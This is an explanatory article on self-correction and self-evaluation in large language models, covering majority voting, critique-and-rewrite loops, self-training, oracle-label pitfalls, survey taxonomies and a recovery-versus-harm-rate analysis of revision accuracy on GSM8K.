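# Self-Correction and Self-Evaluation in Large Language Models

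## What a language model can do with its own answers

Self-correction in large language models is any procedure in which a model revises its own response. A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and the chatbots and coding assistants built on these models make mistakes. Asking a model to check its answer is one of the easiest remedies because it requires no expert, search engine or second model. Since about 2022, researchers have developed several procedures based on this idea. A model may grade its answer, vote among several of its answers, rewrite an answer after criticising it, or be trained further on answers it has approved.

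Researchers disagree about how well these methods work. Several early papers reported large gains. Later papers traced some of those gains to information that a model would not have in ordinary use, and found that when a model reviews its answer, it can also change a right answer to a wrong one. It is still unclear when a model can make its output more accurate using only its own judgement, without an outside check.

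### How a model produces an answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a toy example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the model generates a special token that ends the response.

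Each new token depends on the prompt (the text the user typed) and on everything the model has generated so far, including its mistakes. The model cannot delete a token. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* that if a model samples a bad step, it can repair the damage only by generating more text.

A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. The network first gives each token $i$ a raw score $u_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities after dividing them by the temperature $T$:

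$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 at a temperature of 1. Its probability rises to 0.59 at 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, while at 10 the four words are nearly equally likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the top-scoring token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. However, *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) reports that answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 varied a great deal even at zero. Above zero, answers normally vary, and a model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next.

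The network produces the scores using numbers called weights, which are set during training. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so whatever a model learns from a conversation is lost when the conversation ends. A judgement about an answer therefore has a temporary effect if it is added to the conversation and a lasting one if it is used in training.

Models also do better on many problems when they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car park that holds three cars when two more arrive. The model writes that there are three cars already, that two more arrive, and that 3 + 2 = 5 before giving the answer, rather than answering only "5". At first users had to include examples in the prompt to get models to write these steps, but developers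 now train models to do so.

Developers train a reasoning model to write a long chain of thought before answering, often with checks and restarts. They usually give the model problems with a clear right answer, grade its responses with a program, and adjust its weights to favour the correct ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference between models with and without reasoning using a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and defended it line by line. A reasoning system listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and settled on a coffee bean.

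So the "first answer" of a reasoning model may already contain a good deal of self-correction. This ability may well predate reasoning training. Silver and colleagues planted errors in models' chains of thought and found that a range of models, including some without special training in long chains, often corrected them within the same response. They suggest that reasoning training amplifies an existing ability.

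### Five operations on one wrong answer

Christina is planning a birthday party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests will not turn up. She has invited 16 friends, and bags cost 2 dollars each. How much will she spend? She needs 0.75 × 16 = 12 bags, so the answer is 24 dollars.

The problem comes from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reproduces an answer from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The model subtracted the four friends who would stay at home from the 16 invited, then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75 to get 9 bags and a bill of 18 dollars. The 0.75 already allowed for the absentees, so the model discounted them twice. Stronger models seldom miss a problem this easy, but the arithmetic is short enough to show exactly where each operation acts.

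The simplest step is to ask the model whether its answer, 18 dollars, is right. The reply might be a yes or no, a probability, or a written criticism, and any of these counts as self-evaluation. Self-evaluation alone doesn't change the answer, so its value depends on how the reply is used. For example, a program might withhold a doubtful answer or have the model try again.

One could also forget the 18 dollars and ask the question again. Suppose that five samples come out as 24, 18, 24, 12 and 24 (these numbers are invented). A program counts them and returns 24. This is self-consistency, and for $m$ sampled answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$ it returns

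$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

that is, the answer with the most votes. The program throws the reasoning away and compares only the final answers, so the method in this form suits questions whose answers can match exactly. Nobody asks the model for an opinion at any point. What makes the vote informative, if Wang and colleagues are right, is that correct lines of reasoning tend to meet at one answer while faulty ones scatter. But faulty ones need not scatter. If the double discount were the model's usual mistake and not an occasional slip, the samples might read 18, 18, 24, 18, 24, and the vote would return 18.

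GPT-3.5 went through self-refinement, which consists of a critique and a rewrite. After the first answer, Huang and colleagues prompted it to review that answer for problems, and then to improve the answer based on the problems found. The new answer, 24 dollars, was correct, but the critique misidentified the error. In it, the model retracted the statement that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, which was true and given in the question, and did not mention the real error, the double discount. While writing the critique, however, the model also reworked the problem, multiplying 16 by three quarters to get 12 bags.

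The same prompts can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In another problem from the paper, Terry eats two yogurts a day, yogurts are sold at four for 5 dollars, and the task is to find how much he spends in 30 days. GPT-3.5 correctly answered 75 dollars. When told to find problems with its answer, it worked out that a pack of four lasts two days and costs 2.50 dollars per day, but then multiplied that daily cost by the 15 packs Terry needs instead of by 30 days, and changed its answer to 37.50 dollars.

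After one rewrite, the model can evaluate the new answer and update it again. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses the name self-feedback for evaluation followed by an update, whether the update changes the response or the model itself. A repeating loop needs a stopping rule, such as ending after a fixed number of rounds or when the model finds nothing left to fix. Each extra round also costs money. With the three prompts above, one round of correction takes three calls to the model and two rounds take five. If the prompt tells the model to find problems on every round, each round also gives it another chance to abandon the correct answer of 24 dollars.

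So far the weights have stayed the same, and tomorrow the model may discount the absentees twice again. Self-evolution changes the weights by training the model on material that it produced or judged. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, describe a simple version. Take a set of questions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with no answer key and sample $N$ responses to each. Score every response with a "self-reward" $r_{\text{self}}$, which comes from the model alone; it could be the model's verdict on the response or the probability it assigns to it. Keep the winner for each question,

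$$y_i^{*} = \arg\max_{j \le N} \; r_{\text{self}}(y_{i,j} \mid x_i),$$

and adjust the weights to make the winners more probable. If a worked solution ending in 24 scores highest for Christina's party, the model trains on it and may handle similar problems better from then on. If a solution ending in 18 scores highest, the training reinforces the double discount, and nothing inside the procedure would reveal it.

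### Internal judgement, external feedback and oracle labels

In all of these operations, the judgement came from the model that produced the answer or from a count of that model's answers. External feedback is information from elsewhere, such as a person's comment, another model's criticism, a search result or the outcome of running code. It is not always useful. A calculator would not have caught the error in Christina's 18 dollars, because the mistake was in how the problem was set up, and the arithmetic was correct (16 − 4 = 12, 0.75 × 12 = 9 and 2 × 9 = 18).

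Huang and colleagues introduced the term intrinsic self-correction for revision that relies on the model alone. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) still uses essentially the same definition: a single model writes both answers, without receiving a search result, tool output or known solution in between. The boundary is not entirely clean, because a person still writes the prompts. Liu and colleagues argue that an instruction to "find problems" hints that the first answer is wrong, and such a hint is also information, even when it is false.

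Oracle labels, the known correct answers to test questions, have caused more confusion than any other kind of outside information. Researchers need them to mark results, but using them to decide when to stop revising is a problem. In that setup, a program compares each answer with the key, stops if they match, and otherwise asks the model to try again. On Christina's problem, it would reject 18, ask for a revision, and stop at 24. On Terry's, it would stop at 75, so the model could never change that correct answer to 37.50.

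When a program uses the correct label to decide when to stop revising, accuracy cannot fall, because the model never revises a correct answer. Even random guessing among the remaining options of a multiple-choice question would raise accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when the label determined when to stop, but fell to 74.7% after two rounds of self-correction without the label. In real use, the correct answer isn't available to the program.

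### Why should a second attempt help?

Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can correct its answer did not give the correct one in the first place, when the weights and the problem are the same both times. They were sceptical, arguing that a well-trained model with a good prompt should already give about the best response it can, and that a request for criticism adds to the prompt and may pull the model away from that response. Huang, Block and colleagues raised a related worry about self-training. By the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, reworking a model's own output cannot create information that was not already in the model.

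A model's first answer can fall short of what the model is capable of because sampling is partly random. Liu and colleagues add that a model sometimes gives a wrong answer even though it has the relevant knowledge. Neither point explains why a second answer should be any better, since it is also a sample.

Checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Huang, Block and colleagues use "hidden knowledge" to mean what a model contains but does not readily output, and they give a precise example. Suppose a response consists of an opening and a continuation. Opening A has probability 0.6, but ten equally likely continuations follow it, so each complete response that starts with A has probability 0.06. Opening B has probability 0.4, and one continuation follows it nine times in ten, so that complete response has probability 0.36. A model that always takes the likeliest next token starts with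 A and produces a response only one-sixth as probable as the one it missed. Comparing the two finished responses takes a few multiplications, but finding the most probable response from scratch means searching an enormous space. That problem is NP-hard in the worst case, which means no known method is fast on every instance.

The argument has a gap, as its proponents recognise. It shows that a model needs little computation to work out the probability it assigns to a response, but a probable response may still be false. The proponents did find that one small model tended to assign higher probability to correct solutions than to incorrect ones on a set of mathematics problems. This finding doesn't show that a model can express that difference when someone asks "is this right?", and GPT-3.5's critique of its gift-bag answer gives some reason to doubt that it can.

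The other reply, which does not rely on checking, is that a second pass adds computation. The network does a limited amount of work for each token, so a problem that needs more steps requires more tokens, and a critique supplies them as a chain of thought does. Liu and colleagues develop this view, arguing that a revised answer depends on the question, the first reasoning, the first answer and the critique, which is more worked material than was available for the first answer. They cite a proof that feeding output back in as input lets networks of this type solve harder problems, although the proof holds for some possible weights, not necessarily those that training produces.

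On this account the order of writing matters, because reasons written after a verdict come too late to inform it. Liu and colleagues tried both orders with GPT-3.5 on a set of commonsense questions, starting from answers given without a chain of thought. With the verdict first, accuracy fell from 75.35% to 74.77%. With the reasons first, it rose to 75.92%, the same as the model scored in a single pass with a chain of thought. The differences are tiny, but the match suggests that the second pass may have achieved nothing that a more careful first pass would not have.

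Both replies could be true, of different models or tasks, but they predict different things. If checking an answer is easier than producing one, a model should be able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones well above chance, and it should mostly revise the wrong ones. If the improvement comes from extra computation, critiquing and rewriting an answer should help no more than spending the same number of tokens on a longer first attempt or on a few more sampled answers for a majority vote.

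## How researchers tell the methods apart

Testing either explanation requires knowing which procedure an experiment ran, and the names of the methods are a poor guide. Some researchers reserve "self-correction" for a model that rewrites its own answer using only its own judgement. Others include tools that run the model's code, and some include majority voting. Four surveys published in 2024 each drew the boundaries differently. As a result, the same finding can count as evidence for self-correction under one definition and against it under another.

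### What the model judges and what it changes

The widest scheme comes from Liang and colleagues, who write the two steps of self-feedback, evaluation and update, as equations. Take a question and a set $\mathcal{Y}$ of outputs that a model $\mathcal{M}$ has produced for it, whether one answer or several. The first step turns that set into a signal $f$:

$$f = \mathrm{SelfEvaluate}_{\mathcal{M}}(\mathcal{Y})$$

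The second step uses the signal to produce either a new response $y'$ or a new model $\mathcal{M}'$:

$$y' = \mathrm{SelfUpdate}_{\mathcal{M}}(\mathcal{Y}, f) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathcal{M}' = \mathrm{SelfUpdate}_{\mathcal{M}}(\mathcal{Y}, f)$$

When GPT-3.5 revised its gift-bag answer, $\mathcal{Y}$ held only the 18-dollar solution, $f$ was the written critique, and $y'$ was the 24-dollar solution. In the vote, $\mathcal{Y}$ was {24, 18, 24, 12, 24}, $f$ was the count (three for 24, one each for 18 and 12), and $y'$ was 24. Training the model on the winning solution would produce $\mathcal{M}'$. The equations don't guarantee an improvement, since they also describe the yogurt problem, where the critique made a correct answer wrong.

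Liang and colleagues define self-feedback in a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, the feedback improves the particular model or response it came from. In the broad sense, several models may judge one another's answers, or the feedback may be used to train a different model. A tool can also evaluate the answers, so even a compiler's error message counts as self-feedback.

The signal can take four forms. A scalar signal is a number, such as a vote count or a probability. A textual signal is a written critique. A contrastive signal comes from comparing candidates and preferring the one that scores best, without a written critique. The fourth form, external feedback, can overlap with the others because it describes a signal's source rather than its format. An error message, for example, is both external and textual. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, by Pan, Saxon and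 colleagues, avoids this overlap by recording source and format separately.

Liang and colleagues also sort methods by the level at which the outputs in $\mathcal{Y}$ arise. As an illustration, they asked Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to count the full stops in a short string of punctuation. At the response level, they sampled five complete answers and got 5, 3, 3, 3 and 3. At the decoding level, where software picks each token, they tried five rules for picking and got 4, 4, 3, 4 and 4. At the latent level, which concerns the network's internal activity, they switched off all but one attention head in a layer (attention heads are the components that draw information from earlier tokens) and recorded which token was then most likely. Six such trials, from the lower layers to the upper ones, gave 0, 0, 5, 4, 4 and 4. One question put to one small model can't establish a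 pattern, but it shows that "several answers from the same model" can mean quite different things.

A method can act at any of these levels. Self-Refine, the best-known critique-and-rewrite loop, works on complete responses. Self-Evaluation Decoding works on single tokens. It looks for positions where the model is torn between continuations, and one test for such a position compares the two likeliest tokens:

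$$\frac{p_{\text{second}}}{p_{\max}} \ge \delta$$

After "So long and thanks for", the toy model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, a ratio of 0.75. With a threshold $\delta$ of 0.7 (an invented value), the software would pause there, score the competing continuations and choose between them. It would do this before adding the next token, so there is no finished answer to revise.

Inference-Time Intervention acts at the latent level. Researchers first train probes, small classifiers that read the network's activity, to find attention heads that distinguish true answers from false ones. They then strengthen the effect of those heads while the model answers, without changing its weights. Training the probes requires answers already labeled true or false, so the method depends on outside information even though it adjusts only the network's internal activity.

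The level also limits who can use a method. Anyone who can use a chatbot can ask it for a critique, but reading token probabilities requires more access, and changing internal activity requires access to the model itself.

### When the correction happens

Pan and colleagues break correction into three jobs, which they compare to a patient, a doctor and a treatment. A language model turns an input $x$ into an output $\hat{y}$. A critic turns the pair into feedback $c$, and a refiner turns all three into a revised output:

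$$\hat{y} = M(x), \qquad c = C(x, \hat{y}), \qquad y_{\text{new}} = R(x, \hat{y}, c)$$

In Self-Refine, the same model generates an output, critiques it and refines it, using a different prompt for each step. In other methods, the critic may be a second model or a program, and some refiners correct the language model itself instead of its output.

Researchers mainly divide the methods by when correction happens. Training-time correction uses feedback to change the model's weights. Post-hoc correction revises a complete output without changing the weights. Generation-time correction falls between the two and includes two rather different strategies, which are sampling many complete answers and having a critic pick the best, and judging each step of an answer as it appears. Tree of Thoughts, for example, can have a model rate partial solutions to an arithmetic puzzle as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible",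 then continue the search from the promising ones.

Pan and colleagues count ranking as generation-time correction, which is odd because, as they note, the critic has to wait until every candidate is complete. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues use the term only for feedback on intermediate steps. They count Tree of Thoughts as ranking, which they exclude from self-correction altogether. The two surveys therefore list different methods under generation-time correction.

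*A Survey on Self-Evolution of Large Language Models* (Tao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) places single corrections within a longer cycle of four phases. In the first, experience acquisition, the model takes up a goal such as more accurate reasoning, works on tasks it may have created itself, and collects feedback on its solutions. Experience refinement then discards bad solutions or repairs flawed ones. The updating phase incorporates what remains into the model, and the evaluation phase assesses the updated model to set the goal for the next round.

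Voting and rewriting both fall under the second phase of this cycle. Tao and colleagues list self-consistency as a filter, because it separates answers worth keeping from the rest, and Self-Refine as a way to repair them. In the updating phase, a developer can change the weights or the system can store lessons as text for the model to read later, so what they call self-evolution doesn't require training.

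The following table sorts nine methods by what they do. The true-or-false question is a form of self-evaluation that uses the probability the model gives to "true". Self-Debug runs the model's code and gives the result back to the model. Self-Improve trains a model on answers chosen by a vote among its own outputs, and STaR trains it on reasoning that reached the known correct answer.

| Method | What it judges | Signal, and where it comes from | What it changes | Do the weights change? |
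|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false question | One proposed answer | Probability of "true", from the same model | Nothing by itself | No |
| Self-Consistency | The final answers of several samples | Vote count, from the model's own samples | Which answer the user receives | No |
| Self-Refine | A complete response | Written critique, from the same model | The response | No |
| Tree of Thoughts | Partial solutions | Ratings, from the same model | Which partial solution to extend | No |
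| Self-Evaluation Decoding | Rival next tokens | Comparison of scores, from the same model | The next token | No |
| Inference-Time Intervention | Activity of attention heads | Probe readings, learned from labelled answers | The network's activity during the answer | No |
| Self-Debug | A program the model wrote | Result of running the program | The program | No |
| Self-Improve | Several answers to each training question | Vote count, from the model's own samples | The model | Yes |
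| STaR | Reasoning and its final answer | Match with the known correct answer | The model | Yes |

Self-Consistency and Self-Improve use the same signal, but Self-Consistency discards it after answering a single question, while Self-Improve trains on it. STaR closely resembles Self-Improve, but it uses known answers instead of that signal to choose which reasoning to train on. Pan and colleagues nonetheless list the language model as the source of STaR's feedback.

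### Is a vote a correction?

Liang and colleagues count voting as a form of self-feedback. Kamoi and colleagues define self-correction as using a language model to refine a model's response during inference (when the trained model answers questions). They exclude voting because it doesn't refine any response and because it assumes the model is already reasonably likely to produce correct answers.

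The first and stronger ground is that a vote can only return an answer that is already among the samples. If all five samples for Christina's party came out at 18 dollars, the vote would return 18, whereas a critique might still lead to 24. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) splits the success of methods that choose among samples into coverage, the chance that at least one sample is correct, and the quality of the rule that picks one. A vote therefore can't be correct more often than its coverage allows. A rewrite doesn't have this limit, but it can introduce a new wrong answer.

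The second ground separates the methods less clearly, because rewriting, like the other method, can succeed only if the model has some chance of producing the right answer.

The interpretation of a comparison depends on whether voting counts as self-correction. Suppose a vote beats a critique and rewrite that uses the same amount of compute. The result is a success for self-correction if voting is one form of it, but a reason not to bother with self-correction if voting is an alternative. Kamoi and colleagues treat voting as an alternative that experimenters should include for comparison. This convention is more useful because the open question about critiques is whether they add anything that extra samples do not. Pan and colleagues reason the same way about debates, in which several models read one another's answers and revise their own. They attribute most of the improvement to the voting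 involved.

### How much outside help still counts as "self"

Kamoi and colleagues count a method as self-correction if a language model does the rewriting, even when the feedback comes from tools. Pan and colleagues use the term for a single model that criticises and refines its own output, and they put tool-based methods in a separate class. CRITIC, in which a model checks its answers with search engines and code interpreters, is therefore self-correction in the first survey and correction with external feedback in the second. Both surveys use "intrinsic" for correction without any outside help, so that term is the safer guide.

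Debate among copies of one model is harder to classify. In an early experiment, several copies of a model each answered an arithmetic question, read the others' solutions and revised their own. Liang and colleagues count debate as self-feedback in the broad sense, Kamoi and colleagues list it under cross-model correction, and Pan and colleagues describe it as learning from external feedback. But if the copies have the same weights and see only the question and one another's answers, they get no outside information, and the procedure amounts to sampling several answers and letting the model read them. Debate between different models can add outside information, since each may know things the others do not.

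Special training raises the same problem. A model trained on critiques written by people or by a stronger model may correct its answers without help, but some of the help is now in its weights. For this reason, Kamoi and colleagues discuss fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) alongside tools and search, separately from intrinsic correction. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for comparing correction methods, also separates them into intrinsic, external and fine-tuned methods.

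### One name for several methods

The methods' names are also confusing. "Self-Evaluation" is the published name of the true-or-false question, but Liang and colleagues also use it for the whole first step of their scheme, so they had to add a citation whenever they meant the method. They also object to the names Self-Improve and Self-Improvement, since the first method trains on majority answers and the second on data from a tree search. Self-Correct trains a separate model to do the correcting.

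Researchers label Reflexion, a method from 2023, in different ways, and any one label can mislead. Pan and colleagues give its feedback source as the language model, while Tao and colleagues list it among methods that learn from their environment. Kamoi and colleagues class it as unrealistic because its feedback came from comparing answers with the correct ones. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* lists it as both intrinsic and external. These labels can coexist because Reflexion has two parts. First, a signal shows whether the attempt succeeded, such as an error message from running code or a match with the right answer. The model then writes a reflection on what went wrong. The reflection on its own looks like self-criticism, but whether the correction is intrinsic depends on the signal, which can differ between experiments that all use the name Reflexion.

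A single run of self-correction involves several abilities. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates noticing that an answer is wrong, finding the error, and repairing it. In a problem about gift bags, GPT-3.5 reached the right number but identified the wrong sentence as the error, which suggests that a model can repair an answer without finding the error.

### Newer classifications

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 have mostly moved away from asking what counts as correction. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues classify methods by how they use extra computation while answering. Parallel scaling produces several answers and combines them, for example by voting. In sequential scaling, each state builds on the one before, $n_{t+1} = R(n_t, p)$, where $p$ is the problem and $n_t$ the current draft or partial solution. Hybrid scaling alternates between branching out and selecting. *Recursive Self-Aggregation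 Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar division and also classifies methods by how they verify candidates. Under these schemes, voting and rewriting are just two ways to use extra computation, which fits the suspicion that a second pass helps mainly by adding computation. The drawback is that a critique and an ordinary chain of thought fall into the same class, since both build on earlier text.

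Other surveys sort by how long an improvement lasts. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) divides self-evolution into changes made while a system works on a task and changes made between tasks. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same division and counts a written self-critique during a task as evolution. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) includes even rewriting answers with fixed weights under "deployment-time self-evolution". But it distinguishes a refined answer, which is gone when the task ends, from weight updates that last for a session and from changes to a system's memory and surrounding software, which accumulate.

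Readers can't tell from the term "self-evolution" alone whether a method changes a model's weights. In *Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026), a model sees how it performed on one batch of problems and rewrites its own instructions before the next. Only the text in the prompt changes during this process, although the developers trained the model beforehand to rewrite it well.

A third group borrows the idea of metacognition from psychology, where it means monitoring one's own thinking and using the result to control what one does next. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, found no agreed definition for language models. Many papers use the word for any procedure in which a model reflects on an output and revises it, which Liu, Gani and colleagues consider only loosely connected to the psychological idea. They still include such papers but warn against confusing metacognition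 with simple reflection.

The psychological definition of self-correction is stricter than most because it requires the model's own judgement to affect what it does next. A model told to rewrite every answer, good or bad, fails this test because it has not judged whether a revision is needed. A model that states its confidence accurately also fails if nothing uses that confidence. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (2026) treats monitoring, evaluation, control and adaptation as successive steps, and counts monitoring as metacognitive only if later steps can use it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to any finding through three questions: what the model monitors, how researchers know, and whether the result affects what the model does next. A majority vote would fail because a program counts the votes and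 the model never receives the result.

### Reasoning models

Nearly all the older schemes assume a first answer, a judgement and then a second answer. A reasoning model can go through all three within one response. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues call this internal scaling and describe it with two functions that training has shaped:

$$z_{t+1} = f_\theta(z_t), \qquad \mathrm{stop}(z_t) = \pi_\theta(z_t)$$

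Here $z_t$ is the state of the reasoning at step $t$, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The first function produces the next step, and the second determines whether to stop. No outside program prompts for a critique or counts the rounds. The correction happens during generation, but it can also be post-hoc in the sense that it follows a complete solution in the same output.

Researchers who want to study such corrections have to find the first answer themselves. *First Try Matters* (2025) looks for candidate answers inside the reasoning and compares each with what comes later. A reflection that turns a wrong candidate into a right one is corrective, and one that repeats a right candidate is confirmatory. Silver and colleagues avoided this search by planting the error, so they knew where a correction should begin.

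*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) separates methods that steer a response in progress from those that correct a finished one, and proposes a method with features of both. The method takes a finished piece of reasoning that looks wrong, goes back to a chosen point inside it, and inserts a fixed instruction as a new user message. A separately trained component picks the point, and the model doesn't write a critique. This is self-correction because the model revises its own reasoning, but it is not intrinsic because the model has help choosing where to start.

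Reasoning models also complicate the question of whether weights change. Their weights stay fixed while they answer, but earlier training, often against known correct answers, made them more likely to check their work. A correction can therefore be intrinsic when it happens and still depend on external feedback from training.

Text that reads like checking does not prove that the model is monitoring anything. Among the studies that Liu, Gani and colleagues review, one found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, could not detect the length of its own reasoning. Another found that reflective passages often barely changed a model's confidence. But smaller models trained on R1's output kept reliable internal estimates of how far through their reasoning they were.

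## How to test whether a correction procedure helps

It is hard to establish whether a model monitors its own work, but researchers can measure whether revision improves its answers by grading each answer before and after. Most problems with these experiments come from how they produce the first answers and what they compare the revised answers with.

### Four outcomes and a break-even point

After correction, a right answer may stay right or turn wrong, and a wrong answer may turn right or stay wrong. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls these four outcomes confident, unconfident, critical and stubborn, although a changed answer isn't evidence that the model has any such state of mind.

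Suppose a model gets a share $a$ of $N$ questions right at first. The recovery rate $r$ is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the harm rate $h$ is the share of right answers that revision makes wrong. Revision then repairs $(1-a)rN$ answers and spoils $ahN$. The other two outcomes leave the score alone, so the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

Revision helps when $(1-a)r$ is larger than $ah$. Rearranging gives $r > a(r+h)$, so the initial accuracy at which gains and losses cancel is

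$$a^{*} = \frac{r}{r+h}$$

Revision raises accuracy when the model's initial accuracy is below this break-even point and lowers it when initial accuracy is above it, because a more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers that revision can make wrong.

Zhang reports the counts for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K:

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
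|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 186 | 44 | 230 |
| Wrong at first | 381 | 708 | 1,089 |
| Total | 567 | 752 | 1,319 |

Accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, a gain of 25.5 points. Revision corrected 381 of the 1,089 wrong answers, a recovery rate of 35.0%, and made 44 of the 230 right answers wrong, a harm rate of 19.1%. The harm lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points because the model had so few right answers before revision.

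The break-even point for these rates is a starting accuracy of 35.0/(35.0 + 19.1), or about 65%. A model with the same rates and a starting accuracy of 80% would gain 7.0 points from repairs, lose 15.3 to new mistakes, and end near 72%. The 65% is rough because the harm rate was estimated from only 230 answers. Zhang's 95% interval for the harm rate runs from 14.2% to 24.3%, which would put the break-even point between about 59% and 71% even if the recovery rate were exact.

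Yang and colleagues found that revision lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on GSM8K from 93.6% to 92.1%, but raised that of Llama3-8B, the predecessor of Zhang's model, from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo lost accuracy even though it changed only 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 8.3% for Llama. It corrected 23.9% of its wrong answers, so its break-even point was about 88%, and it started above that. Llama's break-even point was about 84%, well above its starting accuracy.

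The two rates also depend on the prompt. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama3-8B the question again, it recovered 44.9% of its wrong answers and had a harm rate of 8.3%. A prompt that encouraged criticism raised the recovery rate slightly, to 47.9%, but raised the harm rate to 22.3%. With an initial accuracy of 71.0%, the equation gives a gain of 7 points for repeating the question and a loss of about 2 points for the critical prompt. A prompt that encouraged confidence lowered the harm rate to 6.5% and the recovery rate to 32.9%, for a gain of about 5 points.

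Changes from wrong to right answers do not alone show that a model recognised its mistakes. A procedure that discarded the first answer and sampled another would also produce them. On a question that the model gets right half the time, a quarter of the runs would go from wrong to right and another quarter from right to wrong. Average accuracy would not change, but a paper that described only the repaired answers could make the procedure look impressive. Even a net gain may come from better conditions on the second attempt rather than from the model recognising its mistakes.

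### Why did the model start at 17.4%?

Llama-3.1-8B normally does far better on these problems. Meta reported 84.5% in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), using a prompt with eight examples and a chain of thought. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), which compares answers with and without written reasoning, reported a similar score of 85.4% with a chain of thought and no examples. Without the chain of thought, the model scored 18.5%, close to Zhang's starting figure.

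*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) reports an even lower score for direct answers. The model scored 9% when the prompt demanded only the answer and 85% when it wrote out its steps. Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, scored 20% and 90%. In Zhang's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B starts at 21.7%, close to that direct-answer score. The larger Llama-3.1-70B starts at 35.5%, close to its direct-answer score of 37.0% in *To CoT or not to CoT?*

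These matches suggest but do not prove that many of Zhang's first answers came with little or no written reasoning. Zhang does not print the prompt that produced Llama's first answers, and a tight length limit could also have lowered the score by cutting solutions short.

Either way, the revised score of 43.0% is only about half the 85% that the model can reach in a single good attempt. Revision raised the score by 25.5 points in that experiment, but this is weak evidence that it would improve the model's normal answers. At 85%, the model would be far above the break-even point of 65%. Its rates would probably change too, since the questions it still got wrong would be harder and its right answers might be more stable. Measuring those rates requires an experiment that starts from the better answers.

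### What an experiment can answer

Kamoi and colleagues argue that the usual question, whether a language model can correct its own mistakes, combines three questions that need different experiments.

| Question | Starting point | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model improve its best first answer with its own abilities alone? | Best-possible first answer, with no extra information for the revision | The first answer |
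| Can it improve its best first answer with external information? | Best-possible first answer, using that information wherever it could already help | The first answer |
| Is the final answer better than what other methods produce? | Any first answer | Strong alternatives at comparable cost |

"Best-possible initial responses" are answers that the model produces with its best effort, using any information available to the correction step, including tools, retrieved knowledge and special training. A best-possible answer may still be wrong, because the requirement is only about effort and access.

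An experiment is unrealistic if the revision uses information that nobody would have in practice. The standard example is using an oracle label to decide when to stop, a flaw that Huang and colleagues exposed in their re-tests. Kamoi and colleagues hold that such experiments cannot settle any of the three questions. A realistic experiment is still unfair if a better prompt or earlier access to a tool could easily have improved the first answer. A fair experiment starts from the best possible first answer.

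In some of its original tests, Self-Refine used faulty instructions or examples with wrong labels in the prompt for the first answer, but sound prompts for correction. Experiments on harmful language often have a subtler version of this problem. The model writes a reply without being told to avoid harmful content, and is then told to remove it. The reply improves, but it might have been just as good if the model had been told to avoid harmful content from the start.

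A comparison can also be unfair if only the correction step uses external information. RARR, for example, searches the web to check a finished answer but not to write it. Kamoi and colleagues call this design unfair because a search could have helped with the first draft. They are more lenient about running code, because an interpreter has nothing to run until the model has written a program. Such an experiment is fair, though the correction is not intrinsic because it relies on the interpreter as well as the model.

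An unfair experiment can still help someone choose between complete systems, since the source of the improvement doesn't matter for that choice. But it isn't good evidence that a model can improve its own best work. Kamoi and colleagues applied their criteria to studies published up to May 2024 and found no major one that showed prompted self-correction working on general tasks under fair conditions, except on tasks where checking is unusually easy.

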